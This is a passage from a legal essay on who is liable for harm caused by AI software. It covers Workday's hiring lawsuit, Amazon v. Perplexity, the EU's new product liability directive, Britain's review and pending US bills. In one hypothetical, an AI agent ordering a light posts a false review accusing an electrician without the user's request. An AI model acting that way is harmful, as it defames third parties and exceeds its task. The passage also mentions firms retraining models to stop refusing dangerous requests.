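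In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants across the country to join the age-discrimination claim. Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In January 2026 the company argued that the age-discrimination statute does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts agree. Lin rejected this argument, and in March Workday asked for permission to appeal early. In June the court held that Workday must also face claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). FMG Law adds that Mobley may argue that the software used gaps in employment as a proxy for disability. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated.

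Workday's best objection is that an agent normally acts under its principal's control, and an employer cannot see the rules by which the software ranks people. Chang answers that a right to control is enough even if nobody uses it, and that employers can override a result, switch off a feature or end the contract. This is a fair reading of agency law, but customers have much the same powers over almost any software they rent, so those powers don't distinguish Workday from a company that merely stores applications in a database. Lin drew the better distinction, that Workday's software allegedly does part of the hiring.

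This reasoning applies whether the software is a product, a service or information, because the statute is about who takes part in a hiring decision. For the same reason, it would not help the houseguest, whose claims don't depend on the word "agent". The agency theory adds a defendant, but applicants can still sue the employers.

### What a contract can and cannot shift

Companies in a supply chain use contracts to decide in advance which of them will bear a loss. One company may promise to reimburse another, which lawyers call an indemnity, or limit its own liability. Suppose the guest wins $2 million from the repair company, whose contract with the developer caps the developer's liability at the previous year's fees of $60,000. Even if the fault was in the model, the repair company may recover only $60,000 from the developer and have to pay the other $1.94 million itself or through insurance.

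The cap does not bind the guest, because she never agreed to it. She could sue the developer for the full $2 million. If the repair company had promised to indemnify the developer, the developer could then demand the money from the repair company, but a small company might be unable to pay. The contract therefore affects who finally bears the loss without reducing what the companies owe her.

The subscriber is in a weaker position, because he accepted the repair company's terms. If he were the injured person, an arbitration clause might keep his claim out of court. Whether the terms could end the claim depends partly on whether the chatbot is classed as a product or a service. Under section 18 of the 1998 Restatement, a waiver does not defeat a product liability claim for personal injury from a new product. If the chatbot is a service, many states will enforce a clear waiver of ordinary negligence,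 at least for nonessential services. British law is stricter and does not let a business use its terms to avoid liability to a consumer for negligently causing death or injury.

Chang points out that agency depends on the actual relationship, so a contract calling Workday an independent contractor would also not settle whether Workday is its customers' agent. A company that does have a contractual defence must prove it. Air Canada said its terms protected it, but the defence failed because the airline never gave the tribunal a copy of them.

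### Agents that act for a user

Some AI systems now act on websites for their users, which makes it harder to say who took an action. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can find and buy a product on Amazon when a user asks. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the Assistant sends screenshots from the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next.

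Perplexity had been told by Amazon to keep its agents out of Amazon's store. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The federal law punishes anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorization. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' accounts. The judge thought Amazon's permission was necessary even if its customers had given theirs, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

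On August 4 the Ninth Circuit lifted that order in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes Judge Milan Smith's opinion at length. Smith first considered who had accessed Amazon's computers, then whether anyone had permission. He concluded that the user had accessed them. The Assistant could not have, because it "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity had not, because the user's own browser communicated with Amazon, and receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not give Perplexity access to Amazon's servers.

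Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the same court held that a company needed permission from both Facebook and its users to collect the users' data. Smith replied that the court had assumed access in that case and mostly discussed authorization. He also applied the rule that courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. On Amazon's reading, shoppers who used the Assistant might be helping to commit a crime, and SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that the court thought Congress was unlikely to have intended that. Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, but on September 10 the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continues in the district court.

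The ruling leaves much of the division between developer and user undecided:

- **Control.** The court did not rule out that a developer with more control over its agent could be the one accessing a site. Wu, in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, notes that many agents now run on their provider's computers, which removes the fact that helped Perplexity most.
- **Permission.** The court did not decide whether a customer's consent is enough when the website objects.
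- **The user's own liability.** A footnote says Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. In a comment on McCarthy's post, Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the shoppers themselves.
- **Tort.** The court expressly declined to say whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions under other laws.

Wu proposes asking whose task the agent was carrying out. If the task was the user's, the user's permission to enter should cover the agent, unless the provider is using the visit for its own purposes, such as collecting data. This is a sensible rule for access, and unlike the court's reasoning, it does not depend on where the software runs.

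Asking whose purpose the agent served works less well for accidents. Suppose the subscriber tells an agent to order a ceiling light and book an electrician, and the agent also posts a review falsely accusing the previous electrician of starting a fire. The agent was working for the subscriber, but he didn't ask for the review and may not know about it. The review served no purpose of the provider's either. The electrician would have to ask who could have prevented the review, which brings back the questions of negligence and defective design. Calling the agent a tool does not protect its maker from a defective design claim, since power tools were among the first products to which courts applied strict liability.

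## The European Union's decision to define software as a product

Whether an American plaintiff can bring a strict liability claim over software depends on the state and sometimes on the judge. Courts classified the same gambling app as a product in one state but not in another, according to Mindy Duffourc's abstract in *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026). The European Union has passed a law that defines software as a product for all its member states, but it is still unclear whether a chatbot's false advice counts as a defect in the software.

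### Horseradish and the 1985 directive

The EU's first product liability law was a 1985 directive, which each member state had to put into its own legislation. It made producers strictly liable for defective products, and defined products as movable things and electricity. Lawyers were unsure whether this definition covered software, especially when a customer downloaded it or used it online.

The main ruling on information under the old rules concerned a newspaper. A columnist for Austria's *Kronen-Zeitung* recommended applying grated horseradish to the skin for rheumatic pain. The treatment should have lasted two to five minutes, but a regional edition of 31 December 2016 said two to five hours. A reader who followed the instructions had a toxic reaction to the mustard oils, according to reuschlaw's *Advocate General at the ECJ*.

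Austria's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, which gives binding interpretations of EU law, whether a newspaper that printed incorrect advice was a defective product. In *VI v KRONE* (2021), the court ruled that it was not. The judges treated the advice as a service, which the product liability directive did not cover. They also found that the advice had not become part of the printed newspaper and made it defective, because a defect has to lie in characteristics inherent in the product itself, as *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2021), a note by London barristers at 2TG, explains. The paper and ink were harmless, and the advice would have been equally wrong if broadcast on the radio.

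The result matches the American ruling on the mushroom guide, although the American court was more concerned about free speech. Calling the column a service is awkward because every buyer of the newspaper got the same words. *Product Liability for Information products?*, a commentary in the European Review of Private Law, supports the result but not all of the court's arguments. The European ruling did not prevent claims under national law, so the reader could try to prove that the publisher had been careless.

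### What counts as a product now

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive. Its definition of a product still covers movable things and now also names software. The recitals, numbered explanations before the binding articles, give operating systems, apps and AI systems as examples. Software counts as a product whether the customer stores it on a device, reaches it through the cloud or subscribes to it. The home-repair company therefore could not argue in Europe, as Character Technologies did in Florida, that its app is a service and so falls outside product liability.

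Services are still excluded, except that a digital service counts as a component if a product cannot perform one of its functions without it and the product's manufacturer controls the service. The recitals' examples include the traffic data that a navigation system receives.

The recitals also exclude information, including the content of e-books and "the mere source code of software". A program therefore counts as a product when someone supplies it to be run, but not when someone publishes it to be read. American judges made a similar distinction between a program's message and its function in the DVD case. The directive does not mention model weights. A file of weights does nothing until other software loads it, but once a company builds it into a chatbot, it is at least a component of a product.

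Free and open-source software is exempt if the supplier acts outside any commercial activity. Supply is commercial if the supplier charges a price or collects users' personal data for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If the repair company built its chatbot on a model that a university gave away, the company, not the university, would be liable for defects in the model. A developer that publishes weights but forbids certain uses may not qualify, because the recitals describe open-source software as software that anyone is free to use, change and redistribute.

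### When software is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person "is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts consider what the public may expect, not what the injured person expected. California's consumer-expectation test is similar, but the word "entitled" gives a European court more freedom to require safety beyond what people actually expect. For example, people may know that chatbots make mistakes and still be entitled to one that tells them to switch off the power before doing electrical work.

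The court has to consider all the circumstances. Several of those listed in the directive matter for AI:

- how the company presents the product, so that advertising expert wiring advice would raise the standard
- reasonably foreseeable use, including the predictable mistakes of children and distracted adults
- the product's ability to keep learning or gain new features after its release
- the time when the product left the manufacturer's control, which may not have happened yet if the model runs on the developer's own computers

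A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A notice that the chatbot makes mistakes would therefore help the repair company less than OpenAI's warnings helped OpenAI in *Walters*. However, releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

Duffourc argues that AI fits poorly into this kind of test because it exhibits "behavior", whereas traditional products have static conditions. The law can hold people and companies to standards of behaviour, she writes, but not products. EU lawmakers used the same word in a recital, which states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm the behaviour causes. But they kept a test of whether the product is safe, and the directive sets no figure for how often a model may give a dangerous answer before the whole system counts as defective, so a court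 will have to decide. The guest has a strong case if the chatbot leaves out the circuit breaker in 30 of every 1,000 answers, but if it does so once in ten million, the company could argue that no one is entitled to expect better.

Manufacturers normally have a defence if the defect arose after they released the product. They lose it if the defect was caused by software, an update or a missing safety update that was still within their control. Under the development-risk defence, they can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available, not on what the company knew, so it would rarely work for a fault that repeated testing would have revealed.

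### Who pays, and for which losses

The repair company would count as the chatbot's manufacturer even if it had only put its name on someone else's system. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) draws the same conclusion about firms that sell AI agents under their own brand. The developer and the fine-tuning firm would each be liable as a component manufacturer if its component was defective and made the chatbot defective. If several companies are liable, the houseguest can collect the full amount from any of them, and the companies divide the loss among themselves.

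A component maker has a defence if the fault lies in the design of the finished product, or in instructions that the finished product's manufacturer gave it. The American rule on component parts, which protected the maker of the factory presses, leads to similar results. If the developer is outside the EU, the importer and any authorised representative in the EU are also liable. A distributor is liable only if no responsible company in the EU can be found and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request.

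Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes its manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or changes or increases an existing one. A firm that downloads a model's weights, trains the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and sells the result would probably be making a substantial modification. Fine-tuning through the developer's own service is different, because a change that the developer authorises is within its control.

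The directive covers only some kinds of harm, and only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation. The table applies the directive's list of harms to examples from earlier sections and a few new ones.

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| The houseguest's injury from the electric shock | Yes |
| A medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| Family photographs that an AI agent deletes | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
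| A laptop used only for work | No |
| The fare discount that Jake Moffatt missed | No, because it is a purely financial loss |
| Job rejections like Derek Mobley's | No, because discrimination alone does not count |
| Damage to Robby Starbuck's reputation | No, unless it leads to a covered harm such as illness |

A company cannot limit this liability in its terms and conditions, and a member state cannot cap it. Under the directive, the carelessness of the subscriber who read out the chatbot's advice would not reduce what the companies owe the guest, although her own carelessness might. In the United States, a jury could assign part of the blame to the subscriber.

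### How an injured person proves the claim

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But the directive makes this easier when the defendant has most of the evidence. If the houseguest sued the repair company, the case would run as follows:

1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the saved conversation and her medical records.
2. At her request, the court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and complaints from other users. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The company may have to compile new documents and present them in an understandable form.
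3. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective.
4. The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction injured her. The example in the recitals is an exploding glass bottle, the accident that led Justice Traynor to propose strict liability in 1944.
5. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if such defects typically cause such injuries. An electric shock is a typical result of not being told to switch off the power.
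6. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as she shows that what she cannot prove is likely. She does not have to explain how the model works or why that makes her case hard to prove.
7. The company may rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

The sixth step helps more in some countries than in others. A German judge normally has to be fully convinced of a fact, while an Irish judge only has to find it more likely than not. Suppose the guest can show a 60 percent chance that the chatbot was defective. In Germany she would ordinarily lose on that evidence, but with the presumption she would win unless the company rebutted it. In Ireland she would have proved the defect without the presumption.

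In the crisis-detector example, a detector would have had only a 27 percent chance of saving a particular user. No court could call that likely, so the sixth step would not help the family. The fifth might, because it depends on whether the harm is typical of the defect, not on how likely it is that the defect caused the harm in one case.

### Whether false advice is a defect or mere information

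All of this assumes that the chatbot's answer can make the software defective. The repair company would argue that the program ran normally and that the harm came from information, as it did with the newspaper's horseradish column. The recitals exclude information, and they do not limit the exclusion to text written by people. Lawmakers did include one kind of information in the definition of a product, the digital files that control machines such as 3D printers. This suggests that they meant to leave out information that a person reads and chooses to follow. The company could add that an e-book missing the same step would not make its publisher strictly liable.

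The guest would reply that an e-book's content exists before anyone opens it, whereas the chatbot's answer exists only because the software ran. According to the recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution", and manufacturers are liable for their products' harmful behaviour. A chatbot's behaviour consists almost entirely of words, so defining chatbots as products would achieve very little if words could never be a defect.

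The directive covers products whose only purpose is to inform people. A smoke alarm that fails to sound in a fire can be defective. So can a navigation system that receives wrong traffic data, even though the driver decides where to turn.

The guest has the better argument when the software creates the error. Suppose the repair manual in the chatbot's database says to switch off the circuit, but the chatbot leaves out that step when it summarises the page. The faulty summary is then a fault in the software. If the manual omitted the step and the chatbot quoted it exactly, the case would look much more like *KRONE*. The Munich court relied on a similar difference when it held Google responsible for claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The hardest case is an answer the model composes from its training alone, with no document to compare it with. Even then, the guest can ask the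 question repeatedly and show how often the system fails, which nobody could do with a newspaper column.

The information exclusion appears only in a recital. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them, and no article excludes information. This gives the guest another argument, but a limited one, because the Court of Justice was interpreting the articles of the old directive in *KRONE*, and lawmakers wanted the new directive to reflect the court's recent rulings. The court will probably have to decide. Its ruling in *KRONE* came almost four and a half years after the horseradish column appeared, and a similar wait would put the first ruling on chatbots in 2031.

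### When and where the rules apply

The new rules apply to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026, and the old rules still apply to products placed on the market "before that date". Read literally, neither provision covers a product released on 9 December itself, although a recital implies that the new rules cover it.

The product's release date, rather than the date of the injury, determines which rules apply. A person hurt in 2028 by a chatbot released in 2025 may therefore have to rely on the old rules and argue about whether software was a product. But a substantial modification makes software a new product, whether it happens through an update or through the system's own continuous learning. A small correction would not count, but a developer that replaces the model behind its chatbot with a more capable and riskier one would probably come under the new rules from that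 day.

Member states had to transpose the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's new law covers apps, other software and AI systems from that day and lets consumers claim for lost data. If a country is late, an injured person there cannot use the directive directly against a private company. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the person may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

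National laws may not be stricter or more lenient than the directive, except where it allows a choice. Each state decides how to calculate compensation and whether it covers pain and suffering. States may also restrict the development-risk defence. Finland and Luxembourg did not allow that defence at all under the 1985 rules, and a state that wants to keep such a rule must notify the European Commission by 9 December. A developer could therefore be liable in Finland, but not in Germany, for a flaw that nobody could have discovered.

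### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims in September 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. It would also have created a presumption of causation, so a claimant who proved that a company had broken a duty of care and that the AI's output had caused the damage would not always have had to prove that the breach led to the output. That link is hard to prove when nobody can trace an output to a particular decision in training.

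In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so later that year. Each country's own law therefore still governs fault-based claims, usually without special rules to help claimants with evidence.

The gap is widest for people who lose only money and for businesses, because the product directive covers neither. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The gap also affects claims against companies that carelessly used a system they did not make. Rejected job applicants are better off, since EU equality law already shifts the burden of proof to the employer once the facts suggest discrimination. The withdrawn directive would have closed only part of the gap, because claimants would usually still have had to prove fault.

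### Britain's review

Great Britain still applies the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which Parliament passed to implement the 1985 directive. The Act is "no longer fit for purpose", according to *Product Liability* (2025), the terms of reference for a Law Commission review. The Commission is the public body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considered English judge-made law flexible enough to deal with harm from AI (A&O Shearman's *AI liability*). The two positions are compatible, because judges can adapt the law of negligence to new facts but cannot rewrite a statute's definition of a product.

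The Law Commission opened a consultation on 8 October 2026. Its *Product liability* page lists provisional proposals that would extend strict liability to software and AI systems, however the supplier delivers them, cover lost data, and set new rules on compensation for psychiatric harm. A court could presume a defect in cases of "exceptional evidential difficulties", which sounds like a higher bar than the "excessive difficulties" in the EU directive.

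The British proposals are more explicit than the EU's rules in that they would include the "design components and features" of social media and other online platforms in the definition of a product. American judges had to work out that approach themselves in the social media addiction cases. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to make its final recommendations late that year. Parliament would then have to pass a new law, so a British user hurt by a chatbot's advice will have to rely on negligence or contract for some time.

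### Objections from industry

Companies can object that strict liability for software will raise their costs and discourage innovation. In Britain, the Law Commission's terms of reference include promoting innovation as a consideration in its review, which the law firm Freshfields saw as a positive. EU lawmakers argued that their directive would encourage the use of AI, because businesses would know their legal position and injured people would have the same protection whatever technology hurt them. Neither side can yet cite experience with AI under the new rules.

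The burden depends heavily on the size of the company. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot with two million subscribers seriously injures ten people a year, and compensation is €200,000 for each person. The total is €2 million, or €1 per subscriber. A start-up with 2,000 subscribers and one such injury would need €100 from each subscriber, so it would depend on insurance. The directive offers small software firms limited help. A larger company that builds a small firm's software into its own product can agree not to reclaim its losses from that firm, but the injured person can still sue the small firm for the full amount.

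Companies can also object that the presumptions make them prove their innocence. The recitals state that the directive does not reverse the burden of proof, and the claimant always has to show something first. But at the sixth step, a company could lose even though the claimant has shown only that a defect is likely. This rule is defensible mainly because the company has the model and the test records, and can run experiments that the claimant cannot.

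A further objection is that developers will make their chatbots less useful. The repair company might block every question about wiring, and its subscribers might then turn to a worse source or guess. California's risk-benefit test would let the company defend its chatbot by showing how many people it helped. The directive does not list a product's benefits among the circumstances a court should weigh. The list is not exhaustive, so a court may still consider them, but a company deciding which questions its chatbot should answer cannot be sure that the court will.

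## How American legislatures are changing the categories

The European Union passed a law to settle whether software is a product, and some American legislators want to do the same. Others would leave the classification alone and change other rules, such as which defences a company may use or whether states may regulate AI.

### Declaring AI a product

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that would make every AI system a "covered product". The bill defines AI systems to include any software that uses computational methods, "whether dynamic or static", to make or facilitate predictions, recommendations or decisions. That covers the home-repair chatbot and software that runs Flook's alarm formula or New Jersey's bail scores.

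A developer would be liable for carelessly designing a system, carelessly failing to warn of a foreseeable risk, or breaking an express promise about the system. Even a developer that had taken all possible care would be strictly liable if the system was in "a defective condition unreasonably dangerous".

The bill defines the design of a trained model to include the choice of training data, fine-tuning, testing, and "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system. A developer could not easily argue that nobody designed its model's tendency to leave out the circuit breaker. But the definition also refers to "intended or known" characteristics, so the developer might argue that it doesn't cover a tendency the developer never discovered.

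Under the bill, a plaintiff who alleges careless design must prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. Because of a gap in the drafting, this requirement does not clearly apply to the strict liability claim. If courts read the bill literally, a strict liability claim would require no proof of carelessness and less proof about the design, so few plaintiffs would allege careless design.

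The table compares the bill with ordinary tort law.

| Situation | Ordinary US tort law | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| The houseguest sues the developer over a defective chatbot | She must first persuade the court that it is a product | The statute makes it a product |
| A company sells the developer's finished chatbot unchanged | The company is usually liable as the seller, if the chatbot is a product | The court dismisses the company if the developer is in the case and can pay |
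| The developer is insolvent | The seller usually remains liable | The deployer can be liable in the developer's place |
| A customer loses only money, like Jake Moffatt | Product liability rarely helps, though misrepresentation might | Financial injury counts as harm |
| The subscriber's terms require arbitration | Courts often enforce the clause | The clause is unenforceable |

Under the bill, the houseguest would have a stronger case against the developer than she does now. The home-repair company would probably not get the protection for deployers, because it wrote the application, and the bill defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system. The company might still benefit, because the bill also forbids a developer to limit its liability unreasonably in a contract with a deployer, which could invalidate the $60,000 cap in the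 earlier example.

The bill would let states keep stronger protections. It would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the injury happened before then. National Law Review notes that this raises concerns about fairness and due process, since companies could face strict liability for systems they released under different rules.

The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee the day the senators introduced it. PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed the bill as "Introduced" in August 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

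New Jersey's A5607 goes further for chatbots. Giella (2026) reports in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that the bill would give providers a duty to ensure that using a chatbot "does not cause injury to a user". Read literally, that duty doesn't require a defect, so it would expose a chatbot company to more liability than a carmaker. It also protects only users, so the subscriber could rely on it if he were hurt, but his guest might not be able to. An Assembly committee approved the bill on October 19, 2026 and sent it to another committee, which was still considering it in mid-November.

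Legislators can call AI a product without imposing strict liability. At a Senate hearing about AI agents that hack computer systems, Senator Hawley said "they're a product", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). But the bill he announced that week would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk, is harder to prove than carelessness, so victims would gain little unless they could still bring their existing claims. In *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, Wu (2026) reported in October that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

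### Removing a defence

California's AB 316, which added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code, removes only one defense. Since January 1, 2026, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law creates no new claim and does not classify AI, so an injured person still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong.

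The defence was already weak because US law does not treat software as a person who can take the blame. In Canada, Air Canada's similar argument failed even though no statute barred it. AB 316 also preserves other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. Senators amended the bill shortly before it passed to make clear that these defences remain, according to a California Legislature analysis.

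A company can therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen the chatbot's mistake, which is close to saying that the AI acted on its own. But evidence can disprove this argument, unlike a bare claim that the AI decided for itself. For example, the argument would fail if the home-repair company's own tests had produced the same mistake.

The word "used" covers customers as well as companies. If a subscriber's AI agent posts a false review of his electrician, the subscriber cannot defend himself by saying that the agent acted on its own, but he can say that he had no reason to expect the review.

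### Duties for companion chatbots

The State of California's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually known as SB 243, imposes specific duties. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The company that offers one must:

- tell users that it is not human, if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled
- maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service
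- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot showing those minors sexual images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The law does not specify how to count violations. Suppose a child talks to a chatbot for four hours a day for 200 days, never gets a reminder, and is harmed as a result. The minimum award would be $200,000 if each missed reminder is a violation, but $1,000 if the whole period is one violation.

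Several of these duties match what Megan Garcia alleged about her son's conversations. If the law had applied to her case, she would have had to show that the company broke a rule and that this caused the harm, without needing to argue about whether a missing safeguard was part of a product or an expression. But the duties towards minors depend on the operator knowing a user's age, so a company that never asks has an obvious defence. The duty about suicide requires the operator to maintain a protocol, and a company whose protocol missed a message could say that it had complied.

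A family in that position could still sue under ordinary tort law, because the new duties add to existing ones. In the earlier crisis detector example, the new law requires a companion chatbot to have some way of referring users to help, but the family must still prove that a referral would have made a difference.

The law does not help the home-repair subscriber, because it excludes bots used only for customer service or technical assistance. General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that coverage may depend on subjective questions, such as whether repeated conversations amount to a sustained relationship. Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington have since passed chatbot laws, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026).

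### Safe harbours and federal overrides

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. New Jersey's A5090 would impose a $20,000 penalty each time a generative AI platform fails to prevent specified harmful conduct, but companies that made reasonable efforts would have a defence. Giella reports that the bill was still in committee in November 2026. The bill would make little difference to the houseguest, because it concerns penalties, not compensation.

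Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a federal bill introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from suits over mistakes made when a professional, such as a doctor, uses their AI to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would need to have published documentation about the model. An injured patient might then have to recover all compensation from the doctor. The bill wouldn't affect the houseguest's claim, because the subscriber wasn't acting as a professional.

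Federal preemption, which is unrelated to pre-emption in patent law, could affect her far more. It means that a federal law overrides state law, and most tort law is state law. Republicans in Congress revived the idea in November 2025, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Trahan and a Republican, Jay Obernolte. The draft would override state laws related to AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

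Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that combined an override of state AI laws with a duty of care for AI firms and a power to block unsafe models. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

Whether a federal statute that overrides state law also bars lawsuits can depend on a few words in its text. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst inside a patient during heart surgery. A federal statute overrode state "requirements" for medical devices, and the Supreme Court held that this barred his tort claims because a damages award in effect requires a different design. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a boat's propeller killed a woman. Her husband could sue because the federal boating statute overrode only a state "law or regulation" and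 separately preserved common-law liability.

An override limited to AI development might therefore block the houseguest's claim against the developer but not her claim against the repair company for how it used the model. A federal duty of care would make up for the blocked claim only if she could sue over a breach. If only a regulator could enforce the duty, the developer might pay a penalty while she received nothing.

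### When a statute restricts speech

Damages awarded under ordinary tort law can restrict speech, but a statute is easier to challenge in court. Companies can often do so before anyone enforces it, and its text may single out speech on a particular subject. Negligence law applies to carelessness of every kind, whereas Arkansas's Act 901 let parents sue social media platforms over content linked to a child's suicide, eating disorder or addiction (KTLO, *Judge temporarily blocks Arkansas Social Media Liability Law*, 2025).

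Judge Timothy Brooks blocked key provisions of an Arkansas social media law in December 2025. MediaPost's *Arkansas Social Media Law Likely Violates First Amendment, Judge Rules* reports his view that a law against pushing "certain types of content" but not others is content-based. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to such laws.

Compulsory warnings raise a different problem because they force a company to speak. Courts are most likely to allow them when the message is factual and uncontroversial. A federal judge blocked a Colorado law that required social media companies to tell minors about health effects, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025). SB 243's required notice that a chatbot isn't human is safer from challenge, because nobody disputes that fact. The law's duty to prevent content about suicide is more vulnerable.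 FIRE argues that the government may not regulate chatbot speech because it considers the speech misleading or harmful, just as it may not regulate other expression for that reason.

Courts have also begun to rule on laws aimed directly at AI. Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that in September 2026 Judge Susan Watters ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking Montana's law on election deepfakes. Charles (2026) writes in *Judge Blocks Montana From Enforcing This Law Against AI Deepfakes* that the law banned undisclosed AI in political advertisements. The First Amendment gives political speech especially strong protection.

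California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI, has done better in court so far. The AI company xAI argued that the law violates its free-speech rights and would expose trade secrets. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as saying that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", but a company normally has to show that it is likely to prevail before a court will block a law. xAI's case is now on appeal, and the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief the institute filed in that appeal in support of transparency laws.

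xAI challenged a Minnesota law that allows fines of $500,000 per violation for tools that create fake nude images of real people. Judge Donovan Frank declined to suspend the law in September 2026. According to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026), he found that the company had waited too long to sue. He has not yet decided whether the law is constitutional.

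The law may still fail because of how it is drafted. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) objects that the law applies even when the person in the picture consents, so it could punish a company whose tool puts a woman in a bikini at her request. Minnesota drafted its earlier law on sharing intimate images more carefully, requiring intent and a lack of consent and exempting speech such as journalism. The state's supreme court upheld that law under strict scrutiny in 2020.

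A third xAI suit led a judge to pause enforcement of Colorado's general AI law in April 2026 until after he rules on the company's request for an injunction (NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado's New AI Law* (2026)). Minnesota's earlier law, which had nothing to do with AI, is the only one of these laws with a final ruling in its favour. It is still the best model for a law that has to restrict content, because it defined the harm narrowly and did not restrict legitimate speech.

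The AI LEAD Act does not single out speech on any subject. Congress would declare in its findings that the Act works "without implicating expressive speech", but courts would decide that for themselves. The Act's most constitutionally doubtful part is strict liability for reputational injury. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states may not impose liability for defamation without fault, and calling a false accusation a product defect would probably not avoid that rule.

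### Statute, case law or negligence

The best argument for classifying algorithms by statute is that courts may take many years to do it. Companies can settle the cases most likely to set a precedent against them, as Character Technologies and Google did with Garcia's lawsuit. A statute would apply the same classification to victims who cannot afford to argue the point in court, and companies buying insurance would have a better idea of what they might owe.

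A statute that classifies AI as a product would have its greatest effect early in a lawsuit. If it gets a product claim past a motion to dismiss, the plaintiff gains access to the company's documents, which is valuable even though she must still prove a defect.

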